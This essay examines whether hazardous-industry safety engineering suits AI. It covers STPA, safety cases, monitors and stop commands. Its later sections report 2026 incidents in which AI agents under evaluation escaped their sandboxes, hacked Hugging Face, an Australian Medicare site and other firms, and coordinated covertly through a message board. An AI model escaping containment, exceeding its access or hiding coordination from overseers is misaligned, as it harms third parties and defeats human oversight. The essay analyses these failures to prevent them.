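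Engineers working on nuclear missiles could not wait to learn from accidents one at a time, so they began to look for hazards before settling the design. They relied on analysis because they had few records, and they put less weight on probabilities because the numbers usually don't exist that early. This approach suits AI better than aircraft certification does, but the missile engineers could write down what the missile was for, which is harder to do for an AI system.

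### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has defended importing other fields' methods more bluntly than most safety engineers have. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the "wholesale rejection" of those fields' best practices by people who worry about existential risk from AI was among the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. He counted himself among the people who worry about that risk. A year later he said he wanted a specification of hundreds of pages that set out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error is acceptable.

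Steven Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher, replied to Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes was a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early designs rather than on those projects, and doesn't claim to be an expert in their methods.

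According to Byrnes, his colleagues needed to know exactly what a device should do and what conditions it would meet, from temperature and vibration to sabotage. They also needed a model that predicted the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including what would happen when a part failed. They then compared the model with simulations and laboratory tests. Even when a device passed a test, the measurements had to match the predictions, because a mismatch meant that the model had left something out. A device understood this well could work the first time in a place where nobody had been able to try it, as the spacecraft instrument did.

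Byrnes then imagines an AI as capable as the most capable people, whose owner wants it to make $250 billion by founding and running a company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody can specify what this AI should do on a given day the way an engineer can specify that a sensor must report a measurement every so many milliseconds within a given error. In 1994 even Bezos couldn't have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Much of the AI's value would come from doing things that nobody had thought of.

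The other requirements can't be met for similar reasons. The AI would work in a world that it and other AIs were changing, so its builders couldn't list the conditions in advance. The builders would also have no model that predicts the AI's decisions from its parts. People couldn't make up for this by checking each decision, because the AI would make too many, too quickly.

Byrnes still thinks the engineers' practices are the only way to have a chance of getting a new system right the first time. AI will need this kind of engineering because AI systems will at some point have their first real opportunity to take power irreversibly, and they will have to behave well without a rehearsal. The specification and the tests would presumably concern the AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to write them.

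Byrnes also thinks Achiam has blamed the wrong people. In his view, the companies racing to build such systems, including OpenAI, generally lack the ability, the culture, the time and even the desire to do this work. Both men want more rigour eventually, but they disagree about whether a long list of behaviours is a step towards it. Byrnes thinks the people writing such lists are wasting their time.

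One reader pointed out that Achiam's view seems natural from inside a company because much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing a long specification, covering requests for medical advice, questions about consciousness and so on. The specification grows as the models improve. Another reader added that this approach seems to work fairly well so far. Byrnes's argument is about a later kind of system, which he doesn't expect to be a language model, so today's successes don't refute it. But they make it harder to call the specifications a waste of time for current models.

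### Specify what must never happen

Several replies to Byrnes propose a shorter specification that describes only what the AI must not do, which a company can write even though it may not know what the AI will do. This is close to Leveson's method, in which engineers write constraints such as a maximum pressure and then design controls to enforce them. One reader gave the example of a device that lightning must never strike. Its designers don't need to plan everything it does, only to keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

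Byrnes had expected this objection. A rule such as "don't break the law" is short, but nobody knows how to build an AI that follows it with the reliability of a spacecraft instrument. An AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, and for one that follows their spirit, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

His answer is convincing for rules that the AI must interpret and obey itself, but it applies less to limits that someone else enforces. Troynikov suggests that engineers focus on the physical resources an AI needs, such as electricity and computing power. They could build a switch that cuts a data centre's power and has no connection to any network. The switch is far simpler than the AI, so its designers can understand and test it in the ordinary way.

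Suppose a company wants to stop an AI agent from spending more than $1,000 a day. It could train the agent to respect the limit, or it could ask the bank to refuse larger payments. Byrnes's objection applies to the training but not to the bank's limit, which is ordinary engineering. The bank's limit might still fail if the agent opened a second account or persuaded an employee to raise it, so a hazard analyst would have to include those possibilities. Other limits, such as "never mislead the user", have no equivalent of the bank to enforce them, because checking them requires judging what the agent says. Even the power switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the AI hasn't copied itself to another data centre.

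### Do reliable parts make a reliable whole?

Another reader of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. Car engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause in society, and AI engineers could likewise aim for a model that resists a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time.

Such an improvement can help a lot. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to complete a task and errors are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes the task only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it completes the task 99% of the time.

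Byrnes replied that the 99.99% holds only under the conditions of the test. A car might be that reliable on a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, yet fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. Current language models can be very reliable at a particular task in a particular situation, but they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations, and after years of work people can still trick all of them into breaking their rules. He also thinks that improving the models gradually doesn't solve this. If you fear that a large bomb will ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to set off one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size, and so on.

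A related proposal is to have many AIs check one another, so that a few bad ones do little harm. Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts in this way. If three monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three miss only one in a million. But three copies of the same model may all miss the same 1%, in which case the second and third add nothing. Leveson describes a similar problem in nuclear plants, whose very low calculated accident rates assume that the protective layers fail independently because they work on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption. Anyone who proposes AI monitors should therefore be able to explain why they would fail at different times.

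Production engineers have useful experience, though some of it is discouraging. One who had worked on large cloud systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more money than the last. The team also has to give up features that are too complicated to verify and release changes more slowly. The engineer doubted that a company that made these sacrifices could survive against competitors that didn't.

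### What each side has to assume

Achiam's position depends on people being able to describe in advance what they want from an AI. This is plausible for an agent that processes insurance claims, since an insurer already has written procedures and an error rate it tolerates from its staff, but much less so for an AI that invents businesses.

Byrnes's objection depends on companies building the second kind of AI and letting it act on its own, in conditions very different from any safe test. He thinks the profit motive will ensure this. If governments or customers insisted on narrower systems, such as one that only proves theorems or writes software inside a sealed computer, much of his objection would disappear. It would also weaken if interpretability research let people predict what an AI will do in unfamiliar conditions, because they would then have something like the spacecraft team's model.

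People who want to specify forbidden states assume that someone can recognise those states from outside, and that the controls will hold against an AI that tries to get around them. Those who depend on reliable parts assume that the parts will be used in conditions like those they were tested in, and that failures don't all come from the same flaw.

The systems safety engineer who addressed effective altruists agrees with Byrnes more than this dispute might suggest. The engineer has tried to specify how machines should behave in fairly confined environments, and reports that colleagues began to doubt their sanity over how many ways a machine could misuse an incomplete instruction. Because nobody can list everything that might happen, the engineer thinks safe operation depends on restricting where a system works and having several layers of control, rather than on writing better rules. Gebru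 and Torres use similar reasoning to call for systems with defined tasks. A safety engineer who joined a company that sells one model for every purpose would probably start by asking which uses could be dropped.

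## Has bringing in industrial safety practice worked, in AI or elsewhere?

Hospitals that copied safety practices from hazardous industries have reported fewer serious accidents, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In AI, researchers have used those industries' methods to find plausible hazards on paper, but no published trial seems to show the methods preventing harm from a frontier model. Most of these attempts taught a method to people already working in the field, so they are better evidence about the methods than about whether AI safety needs people with hazardous-industry experience.

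### Nine years at an Iowa hospital group

A high-reliability organisation runs a dangerous operation for years with very few accidents. The researchers who developed the idea studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and an aircraft carrier, and hospitals later tried to copy what they described. People who want AI companies to do the same have pointed to Genesis Health System in Iowa, where serious accidents to patients fell over nine years.

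The primary study is *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (2018), by Cropper, Harb and colleagues. The programme had seven parts: safety rounds, oversight teams, short team meetings called huddles, safety coaches, recognition for staff who caught a mistake in time, training, and a "red rule" (usually an instruction that staff must never break). A committee from several departments evaluated unusual occurrences and counted "serious safety events", which dropped steadily. These events are departures from the standard of care that reach a patient and do more than minor temporary harm.

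This design can show that events fell while the programme was running, but not that the programme caused the fall. The study compares Genesis with its own past, and over nine years better equipment or national campaigns could also have reduced events. If Genesis started the programme after an unusually bad period, some improvement was likely anyway. Genesis's own committee also decided which events counted, and four of the five authors worked at Genesis. However, encouraging staff to report mistakes should raise the count, so a long decline is stronger evidence of improvement than it would otherwise be. It's reasonable to think the programme helped, but the study can't show by how much.

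Nationally, however, Bates and Singh (2018) wrote in *Two Decades Since To Err Is Human* that safety problems were still pervasive in health care and that care frequently injured patients. The improvement in Iowa could still be real, but the national findings suggest that an industry can have well-known safety practices available for years without becoming safe.

Hospitals have mostly taught industrial safety methods to their existing staff. Yale New Haven Health, in *YNHH achieves major milestone on HRO journey*, describes training thousands of employees and doctors since 2014 in habits such as careful handovers and a questioning attitude. More than 500 employees also trained as coaches for their colleagues. A few experienced outsiders may have mattered a great deal in training the first coaches. An AI company that followed this example would teach hazard analysis to its own engineers.

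The company might find the timescale harder to copy, since nine years is longer than Anthropic has existed.

### A stop command that comes too late

The most detailed of the recent attempts on frontier AI concerns a coding agent that works inside the company that built it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues reconstructed a typical company from public documents, gave it a reasonable set of safeguards, and asked what could still go wrong. One of their methods was STPA, Leveson's technique for finding unsafe control actions. It has four steps:

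1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here there are six losses, including people losing control of the company's code and infrastructure. One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match what the model can actually do. Reversing this hazard gives a requirement: the safeguards must always be adequate for the model's abilities.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what each controller can see. There are three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer using the agent, and the agent itself, which controls the code. The safety staff can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.
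3. They ask how each command could become unsafe. It might never come, come when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time, or last for the wrong length of time. For the stop command, one answer is that the safety staff give it after the agent has already produced something harmful.
4. They ask why that would happen. The staff might recognise the danger but have to wait for somebody's approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. Automated systems might also have picked up the harmful code already, in which case stopping the agent no longer stops the damage.

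Carlucci and colleagues assume, from what companies have published, that a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and that some sessions last all day. If an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, the reviewer would find out seven and a half hours later. Companies also block some risky actions as they happen, so the delay applies only to actions the blocks miss. The analysis leads to a requirement that engineers can implement: if the agent works faster than its overseers can react, the system must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up.

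AI researchers might have found this anyway. Ordinary tests of a model would not have revealed it, because they measure the model's behaviour and not how long a company takes to respond. But people who design monitoring for AI agents already know that delay is a problem, and the figures came from the companies' own documents. Two related methods gave less obvious results.

Carlucci and colleagues used the first, STECA, to look for gaps in the companies' published plans. They found that somebody had the authority to let staff use a new model before its full audit, but nobody was named as able to withdraw that permission later. They also found nobody named as having the power to pause a model, or as responsible for the catastrophic risk assessments that California law requires. These people may well exist inside the companies, but an outsider can't check, and a systems safety engineer would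 want to know who they are before an emergency.

The other method, FRAM, is used to find ways that ordinary work can weaken safeguards without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose reviewers receive more code every month, staff switch off alarms that have never caught anything, and managers allow a few more exceptions to the access rules. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they weaken several layers of protection at once. Another problem is that the agent submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may not look for what else the code does, even with more time.

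Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data, so they can't say whether these problems occur at a real company or which are most serious. They also dropped two of their FRAM scenarios, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which is a weakness for this purpose.

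### Sepsis, insulin and pictures

Earlier trials had shown that analysts can find hazards around a model without understanding how it works internally. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues analysed software that generates images from text. They applied STPA and an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and an artist's use of the result. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, not counting workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. Besides technical hazards, the researchers found social and ethical ones, which neither technique was designed to find.

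*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three different systems. One warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, another sets insulin doses automatically, and the third makes pictures for storyboards. The basic steps worked for all three, but the analysts had to adapt them where a system was opaque or its abilities were uncertain. Unlike the two medical systems, a picture generator has no single purpose, and people disagree about what counts as harm from it.

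Both studies looked at real technology but not at autonomous frontier agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the field's usual worries. It presents prompts to help analysts identify ways people could lose control of a system containing AI, and tests them on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover only a simple arrangement and leave out groups of interacting agents, AI that improves itself, and how to align a model. Because the agency is invented, the test also can't show whether the prompts would have caught a real failure.

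In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius, the former vehicle engineer, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. He concluded that the method finds causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, because STPA requires the analyst to ask the same four questions about every command, including routine ones. But he didn't test it by having a second team analyse the same agent without STPA.

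The best evidence of practical benefit in software comes from a Google pilot that Mylius describes. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of one service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made with hindsight, and the incidents weren't caused by a frontier model. Still, it's a good result for perhaps half a year of one person's work. Google's engineers presumably knew how large online services fail, so the pilot combined an industrial method with production engineering experience.

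Companies that want a probability rather than a list of hazards can use probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into steps, estimates how likely each step is, and combines the estimates. According to Carlucci and colleagues, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has used this kind of model for criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. The steps come from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and decades of records help in estimating how likely they are. No such catalogue exists for loss of control, and there has never been a catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate.

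Carlucci and colleagues also set aside several older industrial techniques. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to the parts that failed, so they suit a burst pipe better than a gradual loss of oversight. FMEA has a similar weakness because it mostly considers parts one at a time. The older techniques can still be useful for AI. For example, a fault tree might be a good way to study the switch that cuts a data centre's power. An experienced safety engineer can choose the right technique for each part of a system.

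### Building a safety case, and breaking one

A safety case turns the results of a hazard analysis into an argument that others can check. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend starting with the main claim and splitting it into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence. If all the smaller claims are true, the main claim must be too. Anyone can attach a doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "defeater", to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, its builders must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a residual risk.

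Suppose a company claims that its coding agent can't put harmful code into use. It might split this into three claims: that all the agent's code goes to a reviewer, that reviewers catch harmful code, and that the agent can't change the review rules. As evidence for the second claim, the company plants 100 flaws and the reviewers find 99. This measures how often reviewers catch flaws that the company's own staff invented, but the company needs to know how often they would catch flaws that the agent introduced. Bloomfield and Rushby want a stated theory that connects the measured rate to the one the company needs, and AI testing mostly lacks such theories.

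Evidence can also fit more than one explanation. An agent that passes a thousand tests may be trustworthy, or it may recognise when it is being tested. A good safety case has to address how much more likely the result is if the agent is trustworthy than if it recognises tests. If the result is about equally likely either way, another thousand tests of the same kind add very little.

A more basic problem is that testing alone can't practically show that a failure is extremely rare. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in N tries, one needs about 3 × N tries in a row without a failure. (With a failure rate of 1/N, the chance of surviving 3 × N tries is about 5%.) That's manageable if N is 1,000. But aircraft engineers may have to argue that a critical failure happens less than once in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years of faultless testing. They therefore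 rely on knowing how the system works, but no one yet understands large AI models well enough to do the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in a safety case, so they want reviewers to write opposing cases too. Another common mistake is to define the system too narrowly. In the example above, the company might examine the agent and the reviewers but forget the engineer who can approve urgent changes at night without a review. Harmful code could then get through even if every claim about the ordinary process were true.

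### Who was using safety cases by late 2026?

The UK AI Security Institute took up safety cases early, but mainly as a research subject. Its researchers have helped sketch a possible safety case for an AI agent, showing which claims a company would need to support. Unlike an aviation regulator's approval of an aircraft, the sketch doesn't determine whether a company may use a particular model.

The frontier companies adopted the vocabulary faster than the full method. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to safety cases, although Khlaaf and Myers West object to how it uses them. Anthropic's reports on the risk of particular models sabotaging its work resemble safety cases, because they concern a named model in a known setting. But Mylius examined the companies' frameworks in 2025 and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, with no systematic way of looking for hazards.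 This gap undermines any safety case based on the frameworks, since a company can't show that it has controlled a hazard it never listed.

The evidence for individual safeguards was also patchy. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, developers acknowledged that they hadn't evaluated certain restrictions on their most autonomous agents against the risks they had identified, or how well their follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model. The developers deserve credit for publishing this, but a sceptical reviewer would have doubts about both safeguards.

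In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving its own agents, OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. This would be a substantial change, because companies have mostly thought of safety cases as something to prepare before using or releasing a model. But an agent in training can already run code and may reach systems outside its container. A safety case for a training run would therefore have to cover the container, the network, the monitoring and the people on call, and preparing it would take production engineering experience as much as knowledge of models.

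If the company that wants to resume training also judges its own safety case, the confirmation bias that worries Bloomfield and Rushby remains. Mylius also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because it is so hard to secure the models and rule out scheming. If he is right, a strict requirement might stop training for a long time, and a loose one would let companies continue with a weak case. OpenAI's statement calls for a rule, so it isn't evidence of how such a rule would work in practice.

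### The method or the people?

A newcomer can learn enough of these methods to produce something useful. Once they had gathered the information, Rismani and colleagues needed only a day or two for each analysis of the picture software. Carlucci and colleagues did their work through SPAR, Kairos's training programme, with comments from Mylius. They had one copy of a language model draft about 250 possible causes of unsafe commands and a second copy group these into 35 general types. The list includes several problems that Mylius, who has an industrial background, had raised, such as a shutdown that comes too late. However, the analyses weren't independent, because the later one drew on his.

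Experience probably matters more in choosing what to analyse and judging the results. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. In aviation, the work that can be reduced to a routine is done very well, and failures come from the work that needs judgement. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that the software met its specification, even though the checking methods are quite elementary. The failures come from requirements that didn't deal with every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers hadn't properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

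The same example counts against relying on experience alone. Many people at Boeing had spent their careers building aircraft, and they still missed the hazard or failed to get it fixed.

Some people inside technology companies have doubted that their colleagues could easily pick up industrial safety methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. After short introductions to STPA and FMEA, most liked the structure. But one product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they reward engineers for. Others wondered how to analyse a system with no defined use. These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, and few of them were engineers. Still, the product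 manager's point about rewards is hard to dismiss. If a team's bonus depends on launching on time, a hazard analyst who finds a reason to wait will be unpopular, however experienced she is.

A frontier company could separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a safety engineer's background at little cost. It could ask two small teams of safety engineers and two of machine-learning engineers to list the hazards of the same internal agent, with one team of each kind using STPA. Every team would get the same access to the people who built the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written which list would then check the hazards against the real system, and a year later the company could see which lists had included the problems that occurred. If the machine-learning engineers with STPA did as well as the safety engineers, a training course would be enough. If the safety engineers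 did better even without STPA, the company should start hiring them.

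## Were the incidents of 2026 failures of operational skill?

In 2026 several AI companies' models broke into other organisations' computers, and ordinary operational mistakes contributed to all the main cases. Companies wrongly believed their test environments had no internet access, left monitoring off, or waited weeks to tell a government about a breach. Production engineers and experienced managers know how to prevent many of these mistakes. But security specialists made some of them, and the models also did things their developers hadn't expected. The incidents are therefore better evidence that companies ran their tests badly than that AI safety researchers had the wrong professional backgrounds.

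### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly looking for answers to their test tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also set up a message board and divided the work among themselves.

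OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the faults it had found and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Those leading the response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

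OpenAI began to stop the evaluation after another alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

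### Irregular and its customers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. The other two hadn't noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

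All four incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and began an investigation (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). OpenAI also disclosed a case in Irregular's tests, unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and said that Irregular had paused the evaluations. Google was the last to disclose. In September it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular says it told the affected developers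 in late July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. If so, the cases show one supplier's mistake more than four companies separately losing control of their models. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. A single mistake is weak evidence of poor skill, but the same mistake in several scenarios over several months suggests that nobody had a routine for catching it.

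### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed old runs, and by 12 August it had documented the breach. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September. Emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard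 about it nine days after the email arrived.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to notify people because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to notify them with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future.

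The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the published causes and shows which kind of operational experience is relevant to each.

| Cause | What happened | Relevant experience |
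|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Irregular's test environments had internet access that its customers believed was off | Production |
| Monitoring | OpenAI didn't run its usual monitors on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack; Anthropic mostly checked samples of transcripts afterwards | Production |
| Contractor management | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked it properly before the runs | Institutional, production |
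| Notification | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and used a public tip-off address | Institutional |
| Authority to stop | On-call staff let OpenAI's evaluation continue after the June alert; the company later wrote clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Hazardous-industry, production, institutional |
| Unexpected model behaviour | OpenAI's agents cooperated across separate tasks; Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real | Mostly none, though hazard analysis can help plan for it |

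Experience running production systems is relevant to more of these causes than experience in hazardous industries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security" and says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Engineers who run large systems expect some settings to be wrong, so they check the settings automatically and add a second barrier. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor each run as it happens.

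Another lapse at Anthropic involved filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they didn't run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The failure was hidden but involved no surprising behaviour by a model, and a regular test of the filters on the contractors' system would probably have exposed it within days.

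Managing a contractor takes a different skill. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that security testing contracts usually define the targets and stopping conditions, but are written on the assumption that the test environment works as both parties think. It recommends that customers be able to find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. An experienced purchasing manager might have written that into the contract, but would still have needed an engineer to say which records to keep.

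Experience in hazardous industries is most relevant to the authority to stop an activity. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Refinery operators would find this rule familiar, but so would many people who run payment systems.

### Would an experienced person have decided differently?

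A list of causes doesn't show that experience would have prevented the harm, so it helps to look at particular decisions.

The strongest example is the failure to test whether Irregular's environments could reach the internet. Such a test takes little effort, requires no theory of how the model thinks, and is ordinary work for a production engineer. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

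OpenAI's decision to continue after the alert of 27 June is a less clear case. Stopping then might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI's blog post says that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while its technical report, as quoted by The Next Web, says "could". But an interruption alone wasn't enough in July, when the security team dealt with the outage and closed the gaps it knew about, and the agents found other ways out after the evaluations restarted. Somebody also had to connect the outage with what another team had seen in May. That required either a process for passing on odd observations, which a manager with institutional experience might have set up, or an incident leader who insisted on knowing why the agents were behaving this way before restarting.

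A bank's security team, though better staffed, might have made the same mistake. When a service breaks, engineers usually find the fault, fix it and quickly restore the service. That works when the cause is a bug or an ordinary intruder whose access they have removed. In July the cause was the model being tested, and OpenAI put it back on the same evaluation. A safety engineer who had investigated accidents might have been slower to accept that fixing the faults had removed the danger.

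The Medicare delay is easier to judge. A former official would probably have called the agency's security chief or the national cybersecurity coordinator instead of writing to a tip-off address. This would have saved days, but it wouldn't have prevented the breach, which was already almost two months old when OpenAI documented it. Institutional experience also has limits. Services Australia presumably had plenty, and the news still took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

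### Who was running the tests?

The people closest to these mistakes were often not AI safety researchers. At Irregular, they were engineers. CTech reports that while designing a simulation, they gave a fictional company a name that turned out to match something real. Irregular usually runs a background check to avoid this, and it blamed "human oversight", according to CyberScoop.

Irregular also specialized in computer security. ComplexDiscovery reports that it had raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million, and that its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that the monitoring problems Irregular described seemed like something to solve before offering testing services. His criticism is fair, but it applies to a specialist firm's work in its own field.

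At OpenAI, on-call staff assessed the June alert, and the security team handled the July outage. The published accounts don't include these people's work histories, so some of them may have been inexperienced. But they worked in operations and security, where companies normally hire people with production experience. Recruiting more engineers into alignment research wouldn't have changed who answered the June alert, unless the researchers helped decide when to stop a test.

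Safety researchers share some of the responsibility. They help decide which abilities to test and which safeguards to remove, and they know more than most security staff about how models exploit badly designed tasks. A researcher who expected an agent to look for answers outside the test could have told the security team to prepare for it. The most useful experience may therefore be in working across the two groups, which a career in research or operations doesn't necessarily provide.

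### How the companies moved their staff

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic's security work began in early April, before the July disclosures. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was a likely target for well-resourced attackers. Engineers reduced access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. According to Anthropic, "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies.

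Anthropic already had many people with production experience and was willing to stop other work to use them, yet models in Irregular's tests could still reach the internet that spring. Assigning two of the 150 engineers to check contractors' environments might have prevented more harm than adding another hundred to work on Anthropic's own clusters. Experience helps only where a company has recognised that there is something to protect, and before July the companies treated tests with fictional targets as low-risk.

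OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't give a number in its blog post. It put more computing power into monitoring and set up automatic alerts that notify both researchers and security engineers. The alerts at least address the gap between the team that saw the message board in May and the team that dealt with the outage in July.

Both companies' posts describe reassigning existing employees and getting outside help from security firms and AI evaluators. Neither mentions a senior hire from aviation, nuclear power or another hazardous industry. Since the companies didn't announce a search for people from other professions, they apparently saw their problem as too little attention to testing. They could be wrong, because employers don't always notice which skills they lack.

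### Was it commercial pressure?

Commercial pressure might explain the mistakes better than a lack of skill. People who know how to check an environment may skip the check if it would delay a launch. An experienced engineer would make little difference without the power to delay the launch.

Anthropic's account gives some support to the view that the incidents were failures of operational skill. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Slower production would have left more time to review each environment.

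But the freeze shows that Anthropic could sometimes choose quality over speed, and reassigning product engineers also meant giving up some product work. No published document shows that a manager knew about the open internet access and let the tests continue to save time, though the companies would be unlikely to admit this in their own accounts. If pressure was the main cause, internal messages and meeting notes should show people asking for more time and not getting it, and lapses should be more common just before model releases.

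### Or did the models do something new?

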